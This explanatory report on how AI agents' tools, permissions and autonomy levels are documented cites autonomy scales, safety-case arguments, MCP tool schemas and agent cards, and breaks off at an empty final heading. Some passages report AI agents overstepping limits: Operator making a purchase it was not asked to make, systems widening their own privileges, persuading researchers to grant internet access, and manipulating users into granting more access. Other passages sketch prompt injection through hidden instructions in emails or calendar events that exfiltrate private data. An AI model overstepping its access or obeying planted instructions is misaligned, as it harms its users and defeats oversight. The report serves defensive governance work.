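# Public records of what AI agents can access and do: autonomy levels, agent indexes and system cards

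## What a public record of an AI agent is meant to show

An AI agent is software built on one or more AI models that takes actions through tools, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. As companies have begun using agents for email, code and purchases, developers and researchers have begun to publish records of them. These records are meant to show the public what an agent can access, what it may do on its own and who oversees it.

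A company might give its staff an office assistant, an agent that runs on a commercial language model and has access to a calendar, an email account and a web browser. A supplier receives a message from the assistant proposing a new delivery date. To say what the assistant can do, the supplier would need to know much more than the model's name, including whose mailbox it reads and whether it can send mail or only draft it. If the browser holds the employee's saved logins, the assistant may be able to place an order and pay for it. It also matters whether an employee approves each message or nobody checks them until days later, whether the assistant keeps running after the employee goes home, and whether anyone can stop it partway through a task.

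People who use agents often cannot answer these questions either. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes research by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what their agents could do and when a person had to take over. Some hesitated to type a prompt because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it.

### The parts of an agent

Researchers have no standard definition of "agent". OpenAI emphasizes independence, defining agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and tool use. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent more plainly as a compound software system that contains at least one AI model and acts within an environment. By this definition, the office assistant is the whole system, and the language model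 is one component of it.

A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something. "Email" is usually several tools, since searching a mailbox and sending a message are separate functions with very different consequences. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) treats it as the layer through which a model receives context, uses tools and resumes work after a break. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* distinguishes the two terms, using "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and handles its tool calls.

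In that loop, the model only produces text, so control over the agent's actions is applied in the harness. To send an email, the model outputs a request that specifies the sending function, the recipient and the message. The harness runs the function and returns the result to the model as new input, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. A permission is a rule that determines which tool requests the harness runs, which it blocks and which it holds for someone's approval.

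An affordance is a resource or opportunity for affecting the world that a deployment gives an AI system. Affordances include tools, a saved password, a company payment card and an email address that colleagues trust. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) shows how a system can have affordances without the matching permissions, or the reverse. An AI system may have enough technical access to a social media site to read posts but lack permission to publish any. Another may have permission to publish but be unable to use it because it has no access to the site.

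Oversight covers the ways people can see, approve, stop or correct what an agent does. It is closely related to autonomy, which Feng and colleagues define as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They grade autonomy in five levels according to the role left to the user. Autonomy is separate from reach. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day with nobody watching, while an agent with dozens of tools may stop for feedback at every turn.

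### One model in two deployments

Suppose the company first sets up its assistant cautiously. The assistant can read the calendar and draft replies, but it has no browser, and the employee has to send each reply. If the model misreads a thread and puts a confidential price list into a reply to the wrong customer, the employee should notice the mistake and delete the draft.

Changing the settings can make an assistant riskier even when the model's abilities and tendencies stay the same. If the assistant can send its own mail and use a browser with the employee's logins and a payment card, the same misreading sends the price list to the customer. Other errors that were harmless before could cost money, and an outsider who hides instructions in a web page might be able to steer an account that can buy things.

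How much concern an agent deserves depends on its setting as well as its tools and permissions. Stix and colleagues compare an AI system that transliterates archival documents for the military with one actively used for targeting. Both work in a military environment, but a malfunction has far graver consequences in targeting. Likewise, an assistant with the same tools would deserve more concern at an electricity grid operator than at a florist.

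### Capabilities and the opportunity to use them

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at the AI auditing organisation Apollo Research, gives the fullest account of this dependence. It traces an AI system's effects on the world back to the system's behaviours, which depend on its capabilities, the affordances available to it and its propensities, meaning its tendency to do one thing rather than another. Training, security, the design of the deployment and the institutions that govern all of these come earlier in the causal chain. According to Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), affordances define which capabilities a system "has the opportunity to express in its current situation".

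Sharkey and colleagues then split the word "capability" in three.

- Absolute capabilities are the behaviours a system could exhibit "given any hypothetical set of available affordances", whether or not it can get to those affordances from where it is. A chatbot in cold storage is still absolutely capable of chatting.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do "right now given its current set of available affordances in its current environmental context". A system that could browse the web but has no internet connection is not contextually capable of browsing.
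- Reachable capabilities add whatever becomes possible through "all the affordances the system could eventually make available from its current environmental context". The paper's example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse to a calculator.

B(A) denotes the behaviours open to a system with affordances A, and A₀ denotes the affordances it has today. Its contextual capabilities are B(A₀). Its reachable capabilities are the union of B(A) over every A it could reach from A₀, including A₀ itself. Its absolute capabilities are the union over all A, reachable or not. Each set therefore contains the one before it, and a new tool enlarges the contextual and reachable sets but does not change the absolute set.

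According to Sharkey and colleagues, A₀ depends on how widely the system is distributed, which interfaces and scaffolding it has, whether it trains on live interactions, and what guardrails surround it, such as a rule that it must ask a person before it spends money or runs code. (Stix and colleagues later treated permissions as a separate factor.) A company can therefore change what its assistant can do without changing the model, and Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit whenever someone proposes to widen a system's affordances.

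Reachable capabilities are hard to record because they can be very large even when contextual capabilities are small. The office assistant may have no login for the company's cloud storage, but it can read the mailbox and use a browser. If the storage service resets passwords by email, the assistant can request a reset, open the link and get in, even though nobody listed cloud storage among its tools. Sharkey and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a dangerous system's only outside contact is exchanging text with researchers through a terminal. If it is capable enough, it may persuade them to give it internet access.

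### Inability and lack of opportunity

These distinctions separate two claims that are both commonly expressed as "the agent can't do that". An inability claim means that a system could not do something even with the necessary access, so the behaviour is outside its absolute capabilities. A lack-of-opportunity claim means that a system cannot do something in a given deployment because it lacks access to the means. The behaviour may well be within its absolute capabilities, but it is outside its contextual ones. For this second claim to remain true over time, the behaviour must also be outside the system's reachable capabilities.

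*Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could argue that an AI system is safe, draws a similar distinction using the example of a robber and a diamond. The robber will not steal the diamond if he is an infant, who could not do it even if the owner left it lying about, or if he is in jail. The paper calls the jail version a control argument. Control arguments cover any restriction the developer imposes, including monitoring, so a lack-of-opportunity claim, which concerns only access, is a narrow type of control argument. The paper also judges inability across any realistic deployment setting, which is a more practical standard than "any hypothetical" affordances. Read literally, that phrase would give a system that can press a button almost any capability, because someone could supply the right button.

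The two claims need different evidence. To support an inability claim, testers list ways the system could cause harm and devise safe proxies for tasks that any of those ways would require. The developer then trains the model on the proxy tasks and shows that it still fails them. This evidence concerns the model, so if the case succeeds, the details of any one deployment hardly matter. But it is difficult to complete because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, tests of behaviour can show that a system has a capability but cannot conclusively show that it lacks one.

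A claim that an agent lacks the opportunity to cause harm depends on which tools and credentials the agent has, which permissions apply and who can change them, not on its score on a proxy task. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example argument for a system that is capable of serious harm but restricted from using the capability. The argument needs two further premises: nobody will modify the system so that it can use the capability, and nobody will steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

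*A Structured Approach* groups a model's trained refusals with the claim that the system is not capable of harm. Sharkey and colleagues count refusals as a propensity, because users who trick a model out of refusing (a "jailbreak") show that it had the capability all along. Their classification seems safer, since an office assistant that declines to forward a price list still has the list and a mail account.

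*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety arguments would rest on inability claims and that later ones would need something else. *Safety Cases* explains that a system useful enough to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably also have some of the dangerous capabilities. As models improve, safety arguments have to rest more on what a deployment lets the models do, which therefore has to be recorded.

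### From model cards to agent cards

The older records did not cover deployments of this kind. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release a document of one or two pages with each trained model. Its nine sections included the model's details, its intended use, the data behind it and its measured performance for different groups of people. The paper gave two worked examples, a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. No section was devoted to tools or permissions, and neither example much needed one, since a smile detector only returns a score and whoever receives it decides what to do next. The format spread widely, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed some 32,000 model cards. But the model card for the language model inside the office assistant could be identical for the cautious version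 and the version with the payment card.

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) proposed a record that would differ between agents built on the same underlying system. They argued that such agents can have different tools, and that tests before release miss what is added afterwards by users and deployers (their term for the entities that run AI systems and serve them to users). They proposed attaching an identifier to some of an agent's outputs, for instance as a header on its requests to a booking site, and linking the identifier to further information, which they called an agent card. The card would cover the underlying system, the people and companies involved, and the specific instance of the agent. For the two versions of the office assistant, some of the instance fields might read as follows.

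| Field proposed by Chan and colleagues | Cautious version | Version that acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and services | Calendar, mailbox, email drafts | Calendar, mailbox, sending, browser with saved logins |
| Permissions | May read and draft | May send and buy without approval |
| Persistence | Ends with the work session | Runs until someone stops it |
| People it can directly affect | The employee | Staff, customers and suppliers |
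| Degree and ease of oversight | Employee reads every draft | Employee can read a log afterwards |

With such a card, the supplier could answer most of its original questions. A website could also turn away requests from agents that did not meet its security standards, and a regulator that received a complaint about a scam could trace the agent and ask its deployer to shut it down.

Chan and colleagues did not call for immediate adoption. More detailed cards intrude further on users' privacy, because describing what an agent is doing often reveals what its user is doing, and they suggested that the level of detail should increase with the risk. Their scheme also relies on the deployer to attach the identifier, but people who run a downloaded model on their own hardware have no separate deployer. A year later, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) still found no equivalent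 of the model card for agents and introduced a template with 33 fields.

### Who writes the records

Developers publish system cards, which are reports on a model or product, its safety tests and its safeguards. They also write the product documentation, which lists tools and permission settings. They know the product as it is when they release it.

Outside researchers compile agent indexes, which record the same kinds of information for many agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the current one, draws on public information and correspondence with developers, so it depends heavily on what developers choose to disclose.

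The agent's operator, which Chan and colleagues call the deployer, can publish a record of the agent it runs. One format for this is the A2A card, a machine-readable file that describes an agent to other agents under the Agent2Agent protocol. In the office example, the operator is the employer, which chose whether the assistant may send mail without approval and whether the browser keeps the employee's logins. The supplier could not learn these choices from the developer's system card or a researcher's index entry.

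## Levels of autonomy

The supplier wanted to know, among other things, whether an employee approves what the office assistant does. An autonomy level condenses the answer into a single number. Engineers have graded machines this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment to the levels for automated cars. It adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues for AI agents.

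### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues explain their levels using the same example agent and request, changing only the user's role. The agent runs on a frontier model that can operate graphical interfaces, and it has tools for navigating those interfaces, browsing the web, running code and writing documents. It works on an ordinary computer shared with its user, who asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

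| Level and user's role | Who plans | Can the user take over? | What the user can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | User | The user is in charge throughout | Any action, since the agent acts only when called or after approval |
| L2, collaborator | User and agent together | Yes, at any point | Any part of the agent's work, by taking it over |
| L3, consultant | Agent, with the user's feedback | Perhaps not; the user requests changes instead | The work at a given step, by pausing it |
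| L4, approver | Agent | Not normally; the user only resolves blockers | Actions that need the user's approval |
| L5, observer | Agent | No | Everything at once, with an emergency switch |

At L1, the agent follows the user's work and helps on request. It suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, and it can summarize a report when the user clicks a button. The user decides to read reports before looking at data, then downloads some datasets and opens a code editor, where the agent offers completions.

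At L2, the agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it directly, then divides up the work. The user gives the agent the reading and summarizing but keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. They work in parallel and put their findings into a shared document. When the agent reaches a paywalled article, it reports the problem and the user decides to skip it. If the agent gets stuck in an endless search or cites papers that do not exist, the user can take over that task and finish it.

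The L3 agent takes the lead and proposes to review the literature, formulate research questions and then retrieve data to answer them. The user wants to see the questions before anyone analyzes data, so the agent removes the last step and regenerates the plan. It also asks the user which areas to examine more closely and whether its references are reliable. The user can comment on the document but may not be able to edit it.

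An L4 agent shows the user its plan but doesn't wait for comments. Before it starts, the user can specify which actions need approval, such as anything involving a login screen. The agent then chooses its own datasets and contacts the user when an analysis tool requires an API key (a credential for a software service). Before compiling the report, it asks the user to confirm a format it has already chosen. An L3 agent might instead ask what the user wants from the report.

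At L5, the agent delivers a finished report from the original request. It works around obstacles, revises its research questions and runs the analysis itself. The user can read a log but cannot give input. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for tasks so complex that a user would introduce errors, and for closed environments where the agent's actions have no outside consequences.

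L1 and L4 agents both need approval, but an L1 agent needs it for any action it proposes, while an L4 agent needs it only for consequential ones. An agent that stops for approval before every step therefore has low autonomy, even though its user is constantly approving actions.

### Agency and autonomy

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" loosely, for whatever prompts an action. In practice, an agent's tools limit its agency. An agent with only a calculator has low agency but high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background. An agent that has many tools but keeps stopping for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

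A developer can restrict an agent by requiring approval, which lowers its autonomy, or by removing a tool, which lowers its agency. Agency in this sense is close to what Sharkey and colleagues call contextual capability, since both depend on what an agent can currently access.

### Is autonomy a design decision?

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability and its environment. Their argument has roughly three premises:

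1. An agent's autonomy is the extent to which its design lets it operate without the user's involvement.
2. Developers can change how much involvement the design requires while the model, tools and environment stay the same.
3. A highly capable agent can have low autonomy, if it must consult its user before each action, and a less capable one can work alone on simple, well-scoped tasks.

They concede that capability and environment influence autonomy. Their claim is only that neither one settles it.

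An agent's level of autonomy depends on how autonomy is defined. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines it as the capacity to act without external direction or control. If "capacity" means what the system could do if left alone, all five versions of the research agent have the same autonomy because they share a model and tools, and adding an approval step would not change it. The definition from Feng and colleagues seems more useful for a public record, since readers want to know who is involved in the deployment, but their conclusion holds only under that definition.

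There is good reason to think developers can vary the user's involvement. The research agent is a thought experiment, but *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a real experiment in which an agent composed messages for participants under three conditions. In the first, participants had to approve or edit every message. In the second, the agent consulted them only when it detected a risk. In the third, it sent everything automatically while they watched.

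Removing the user from a task while keeping everything else constant is hard, because the agent often needs something that the user used to supply. In the L2 example, the user decides what to do about a paywalled article. The L4 agent collects login details and API keys from its user, and Feng and colleagues warn that storing these credentials raises security concerns. A developer can avoid storing credentials by having the agent skip whatever it cannot open, but the agent's report will be somewhat worse.

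The premise about capability is more convincing for strong agents with little autonomy than for weak agents with a lot. A developer can always make a strong agent ask for permission. A developer can also remove every control from a weak agent, which would then count as L5 because its user could only watch it and switch it off, but the agent might still fail at most of its tasks.

For this reason, some researchers use an agent's capability to limit its autonomy level. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) present a scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil that assigns each agent a capability level, C1 to C5, and an allowed autonomy level, A1 to A5. They point out that a person may be able to do a task and still need a manager's approval. Reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which sets the highest autonomy level it can be allowed, so a C3 agent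 can go no higher than A3. They then lower the allowed level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at A1, the developers have to redesign the application.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, argue that autonomy and agency are coupled too. As an agent runs more independently, people have fewer chances to correct its errors, so it can work reliably only if its agency stays within what the model can handle alone. They illustrate this with curves that they say are only a sketch, not based on measurements. Both papers give sensible advice about which combinations a developer should choose, but neither shows that developers cannot choose the others, so Feng and colleagues could accept most of what they say.

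A more serious difficulty is that L3 and L4 agents have to recognize when to involve the user. Feng and colleagues list this as an open question, noting that an agent may struggle to tell which actions are consequential. An agent's level is fully independent of its model's capability only where the harness enforces it, for example by holding every login for approval. If the model has to identify consequential actions, a weaker model will miss some, and an agent intended for L4 will sometimes run like an L5 agent.

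Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure autonomy, partly so that third parties could certify an agent's level, but it fits poorly with their own argument. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help and counts as L5 if its success rate reaches a threshold T. If it falls short, a standby user offers approvals and rejections, as at L4, then the kind of consultation typical of L3, and so on until the agent reaches T. The agent's level depends on the least user involvement it needs to reach T.

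The procedure seems to measure how much help an agent needs, which is largely a matter of capability, rather than the role its developer gave the user. It would correctly give a lower level to an agent that cannot proceed without approval. But if two agents had identical controls and one had a better model, that one might reach T alone and count as L5, while the other needed advice and counted as L3. Harder tasks or a higher threshold could also change an agent's level.

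I would therefore claim only that developers can choose the user's role and enforce it with controls, and that the agent's capability affects how well the arrangement works.

### Other scales

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the best-known levels, which grade how a person and a system divide the task of driving a car. Up to Level 2, the person watches the road and supervises. At Level 3, the system does all the driving but may ask a person to take over. A Level 4 system also handles its own failures, but only under certain conditions, such as on motorways or a campus. Level 5 removes that restriction, so the two levels differ only in the environment, which Feng and colleagues leave out of their levels.

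The two scales can also classify a system differently when its user can take over. A car that can drive itself anywhere can be SAE Level 5 even if it has a steering wheel and a passenger may ask to drive, and the car may delay handing over control until it is safe. In the scheme of Feng and colleagues, the user of an L5 agent has no control except the emergency switch, and the ability to take over at any point is characteristic of L2. The same car therefore could not be L5.

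SAE International takes a firmer position on testing than Feng and colleagues. It says that manufacturers assign the levels according to their design intentions, and that no complete set of tests can verify them. A prototype intended for Level 4 remains Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. The levels do not rank systems by merit or sophistication.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their scale from the driving levels. It runs from A.0, where the system depends entirely on its principal (the person or group directing it), to A.5, where it can perform all tasks without oversight. They rate ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3 and a Waymo self-driving car at A.4. The definitions mix what a system can do alone with how closely the principal must stay engaged. If a developer configures the research agent for L1, its abilities suggest A.3, because it could do most of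 the work independently, but its role suggests A.1, where the system performs a single task and the principal directly oversees the rest.

This makes it hard to translate between scales. Staufer and colleagues treat A.3 as equivalent to L2 in their inclusion criteria. But an A.3 system performs most tasks independently and relies on its principal for critical decisions, which sounds more like L3 or L4. A.2, where the principal must be ready to take control at any time, seems closer to L2.

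The same label can refer to different parties in different scales. Lassiter and Bent set several scales side by side, including one by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the user is the "consultant" at L3. Someone who saw only the word "consultant" in a record could not tell whether the agent was giving advice or receiving it. Morris and colleagues also tie autonomy to capability more closely than Feng and colleagues do, because they expect higher levels of autonomy to become possible as capabilities improve.

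The sharpest disagreement is between Mirsky's scale and that of Feng and colleagues. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses Mirsky's scale, which goes up to L5, to rate agents that send email, run commands on a computer and manage files. It places them at L2 because they could not reliably recognize when a task exceeded their competence and hand control to a person, which L3 requires. Feng and colleagues would rate an agent L5 if it never consulted its owner and the owner could only watch it or shut it down. On Mirsky's scale, the same agent would stay at L2 because it doesn't ask for help.

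The two schemes also differ on the calculator agent. Feng and colleagues give it high autonomy because it runs unsupervised. If it can only return results when called, Zheng and colleagues would probably place it at C1, which would limit it to A1, the level for agents that act only when a human explicitly invokes them. Their scheme has no obvious place for a simple agent that can safely run all day.

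### Hard cases

One product can operate at several levels of autonomy. The office assistant might suggest wording when the employee asks, file newsletters without telling anyone and request approval before it buys something. Cars pose the same problem for SAE International, since one car may offer adaptive cruise control at Level 1, a traffic jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4. SAE therefore applies the level to whichever feature is engaged, not to the vehicle. It also rules out fractional levels, so a car's features can't be averaged into a rating such as 2.7.

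This works for cars because the driver uses one feature at a time, but an agent may file, draft and buy in one task. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns models that build and test software, sets a maximum level for each class of action. That approach suits the office assistant better, since its record could give one level for filing mail and another for purchases.

Some systems seem to span levels only because they rarely need user input. Safin and Balta describe a public-sector agent that classifies incoming documents, summarizes them and emails them to the responsible unit. In the original design, an expert confirmed each item. As the classifier improved, the developers sent only low-confidence items to the expert. Safin and Balta rate the system L5 for the confident cases and L4 for the rest. I would call the whole system L4 under Feng and colleagues' definitions, because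 the user is still an approver whom the agent consults when it reaches a blocker, even if no blocker occurs on some days.

An agent's user can be another agent, because Feng and colleagues define the user as the entity, human or AI, that issues the initial request. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot consults a specialized medical agent. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. The medical agent does not become a user if it sends back clarifying questions, because it did not start the exchange.

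The medical agent's level therefore describes its relationship with the chatbot. The agent could be L1, acting only when the chatbot calls it, while the chatbot runs at L5 with nobody able to intervene. The L1 rating would be correct, but it would badly mislead a reader who took it to mean that a person was in charge. Safin and Balta add that delegation raises the autonomy of the whole system when a sub-agent replaces a person who handled a step. A useful record would name each agent's user and give a level for the whole system, with the human as its user.

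Suppose the research agent needs its user's approval for every action, and the developer then has a program approve actions instead, as in the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The agent still needs permission to act, so its autonomy might seem unchanged.

However, the level rises under the definition of "user". The program did not issue the initial request, so it is not the user, and its approvals do not count as user involvement. The person who asked for the report is still the user and now has less to do. The new level depends on what happens after the program refuses an action. If the program passes doubtful actions to the person, the agent is L4. If the agent looks for another route and the person has only a log and an off switch, the agent is L5.

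The answer changes if the approving software also made the request. If a coordinating agent requests the report and then approves each step, it is the research agent's user, so the autonomy level stays low even if the coordinating agent's checks are identical to the program's. This follows from the definition, but it is odd if levels are meant to reflect human oversight.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would allow a different answer, because they accept that external control can come from "another AI system or control mechanism". Safin and Balta classify some automatic checks as limits on agency, such as "tool fencing", where the tool itself rejects requests outside set bounds, whatever the model outputs. Replacing the user with such checks could raise an agent's autonomy while lowering its agency. It might also be safer, if the checks catch errors that a tired user would have approved.

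### What a reader can learn from a level

A level describes the role that the design gives the user, whether or not the user performs it. SAE International explicitly says that someone who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still the person expected to take over. Similarly, an L4 agent remains L4 if its user approves everything without reading it, a habit that Feng and colleagues worry about.

An agent's autonomy level also does not measure its risk. Feng and colleagues compare an L5 agent that can generate revenue on its own with an L4 agent that can do so only after a simple approval. They consider the risks similar, but the L4 agent would appear safer in a test that counts only unaided success.

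Agents at the same level of autonomy differ largely in what they can affect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate both Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools and the Go-playing system AlphaGo at A.3 for autonomy. They rate impact separately, as "efficacy". AlphaGo gets E.1 because it acts only within a simulated game, while Claude gets E.3 because it can also act through other software.

Safin and Balta propose a five-level scale of agency to accompany the autonomy levels:

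- **Agency 1:** the agent works only with the text it receives.
- **Agency 2:** it has safe local tools, such as code that runs in isolation.
- **Agency 3:** it can read external sources but cannot change them.
- **Agency 4:** it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as creating a draft record.
- **Agency 5:** it can make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

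On this scale, an action's reversibility does not depend on who approves it. A payment is equally hard to recover with or without approval. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, build reversibility into their autonomy levels. At A3, an agent may act without approval if its actions are reversible or other safeguards limit the harm. They consider a coding agent's changes to a source-control repository reversible, but not an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process. Both agents could have the same level under Feng and colleagues' scheme.

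Even together, an autonomy level and an agency level would not show what data an agent can read. An agent that reads public case law and one that reads an executive's mailbox could both be at Agency 3. If the supplier learned that the office assistant was an L4 agent, it could infer that an employee must approve consequential actions. It still would not know which actions counted as consequential, whose mail the assistant could read or whether it had a payment card.

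## Listing tools and permissions

To learn what the office assistant can access, the supplier could ask for a list of its tools. For the version that acts alone, the list might be "calendar, mailbox search, email sending, browser". A list that gives only names would leave most of the supplier's questions unanswered.

### What an entry needs

A useful entry covers the tool's name, the actions it makes possible, the account or data it acts on, and the rule that limits it. If the employer had added a few limits, the assistant's entries might look like this:

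| Tool | Possible actions | Account or data | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Read, create, move and delete appointments | One employee's calendar | Read only |
| Mailbox search | Read any message or attachment | The employee's mailbox, including price lists | No limit |
| Email sending | Write to anyone, with attachments | The employee's address | Employee approves messages to new recipients |
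| Browser | Open pages, fill in forms, place orders | Every site with a saved login, and the company's payment card | Employee approves purchases |

The names and actions would be the same at every company that uses the product. The accounts and rules depend on who connects the assistant and how the employer configures it, so a developer cannot include them in one published list for all its customers.

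What enforces a rule also matters. If the assistant's calendar login is read-only, the calendar service itself will reject any change. If the login allows changes and the harness blocks them, the protection depends on the harness working. A rule that exists only in the model's training or instructions is weaker still. OpenAI trained its agent Operator to ask before irreversible actions such as purchases, but Stix and colleagues mention a case in which it bought something after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. A record that listed "asks before buying" would have misled that user, even though it described the design correctly.

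Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) point out in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* that tool names are a poor guide to what an agent can do. Several differently named search tools do much the same thing, while a single connector to the code-hosting site GitHub lets an agent both read proposed changes and commit code. Their framework, developed at Singapore's government technology agency, therefore classifies agents by what they can do, with categories such as "business transactions", "computer use" and "code execution". These categories should go out of date more slowly than a list of products. But the supplier still could not tell from a "business transactions" entry whose money the assistant can spend.

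### Tools that cover many actions

Some tools have no fixed set of actions. A terminal, which runs typed commands, is one entry in a list of tools, but it lets an agent run any program that its account on the computer is allowed to run, and often install or write more. A browser lets the agent use any website it can open, and each saved login lets it do whatever the account's owner can do on that site.

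Open-ended tools can also make a list incomplete. Stix and colleagues give the example of an AI system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials, which it could use to allocate itself resources or widen its own privileges. They note that a system with permission to run arbitrary code can do so without its user's knowledge. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, a list of tools describes a system's contextual capabilities, but a terminal may greatly enlarge its reachable capabilities.

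Even narrow tools can be dangerous in combination. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post on labels for tools discusses the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's term for an agent that can read private data, encounters untrusted content and can communicate externally. Language models cannot reliably distinguish their user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in a web page or email. An attacker can therefore use planted instructions to make the agent read private data and send it out. Researchers demonstrated this with a malicious calendar event, a calendar connector and a tool that runs code.

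The office assistant needs only two ordinary tools to meet all three conditions, and neither tool's entry would alarm a reader on its own. Mailbox search gives it access to private data and to messages from strangers, and email sending lets it pass the data on. An outsider could email the employee with hidden instructions to reply with the latest price list. The rule on new recipients might stop this, but not if the attacker had taken over an existing customer's account.

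### Tools that users add later

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common format for connecting AI applications to outside services. Granados (2026) explains that MCP is needed because a model without tools can only suggest steps, such as opening the calendar or sending an email, which the user must then carry out. MCP's software kits now have more than 400 million downloads a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

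A service that supports MCP runs a server, often called a connector. The agent's harness requests a list of tools from the server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that each entry has a name, a description and a schema of the inputs the tool accepts. A weather tool, for instance, might accept a city name or zip code as its one input. The server, not the harness, runs whichever tool the model chooses.

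This list is precise and machine-readable, but it is not enough for a public record because the schema describes a tool's inputs and leaves out what using the tool can do. One of the specification's examples is a tool called "execute_sql", which accepts a region and any database query as text. Whether the agent can use it to delete customer records depends on the permissions of the database account behind it, and the entry has no required field for those permissions.

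The list can also change. A server may add or remove tools over time, and it may offer different tools to callers with different authorization, so two employees with the same connector could have assistants with different abilities. Users can also connect more servers. If an employee connects the company's accounting service, the assistant might gain a tool for issuing refunds, while the developer's published list stays the same. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and users' settings vary.

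MCP lets developers label a tool's behaviour. Four optional labels indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes may be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with an open-ended outside world. An unlabelled tool is treated as potentially destructive and open to the outside world. However, the labels are only hints, and nothing enforces them. A malicious server could label a tool "read-only" even though it deletes files, so the harness has to treat labels as unreliable unless there is a separate reason to trust the server.

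The labels are more useful when a company runs both the agent and the server, because the harness can skip confirmation for tools that only read data. The MCP post recommends network controls or a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) for anything that needs a guarantee, such as keeping data inside the company. A public record that only copied the labels would repeat the tool authors' own descriptions, with no evidence that they are correct.

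### Access inherited from the user

An agent often works through its user's accounts and so has all of that user's access rights. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) reports that this "permission inheritance" was a major worry in interviews with ten AI governance practitioners. A practitioner in healthcare described an employee with access to protected health information who creates an agent and shares it with a colleague who lacks that access. The colleague can then get the information by asking the agent. Anyone who compromises the agent also gains all of its creator's access.

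The office assistant could cause the same problem without any change to its tools. If the finance director set it up and then shared it with the purchasing team, "mailbox search" might let the whole team read messages about salaries.

A connector can create a similar gap when it uses its own credentials to serve many people. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, warns that such a server is in the position of a "confused deputy", a program that someone with few permissions can get to use its broader ones. The server therefore has to check on every request that the caller owns what it asks for. Otherwise, an agent could open another customer's shopping cart by supplying that cart's number.

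A record needs to identify the person whose rights the agent uses and the people who can give it instructions, because readers can't learn either from a tool's name.

### Context, affordances and permissions

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix and colleagues, offers a more systematic way to fill these gaps. It is meant as advice on limiting the risk from advanced AI, not as a format for public records, but each of its three factors would add information to such a record.

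**Deployment context** would show where and why the employer uses the assistant, and which other systems a mistake could spread to. Stix and colleagues count a context as high-stakes if malfunctions there would have severe effects and would be likely to cascade because of complexity or a lack of time to respond. Their examples are critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development.

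**Affordances** include accounts, money and credentials as well as tools. Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether the task requires each one, then considering every action it could enable. This might reveal that an agent could get into the company's cloud storage by resetting a password.

**Permissions** would show what the assistant may do with each affordance. The recommendation is to grant only the permissions the task needs and to weigh each one's benefit against the human oversight it removes.

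Listing affordances and permissions separately would help the supplier understand a change in the assistant's access. If the employer removes the payment card, the assistant loses an affordance and cannot pay unless it finds another means. If the employer keeps the card but requires approval, the assistant still has the means to pay, and safety depends on the approval step. Some limits, such as a read-only login, fit both categories, and the record can put them in either as long as it explains how they work.

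The advice to consider every action is impractical for a terminal or browser, because nobody can list every action these tools allow. A better entry for them would probably list the files, networks and accounts the agent cannot reach from inside its sandbox. The entry would also need a date, since Stix and colleagues recommend reassessing all three factors at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. They also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access.

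### The A2A card

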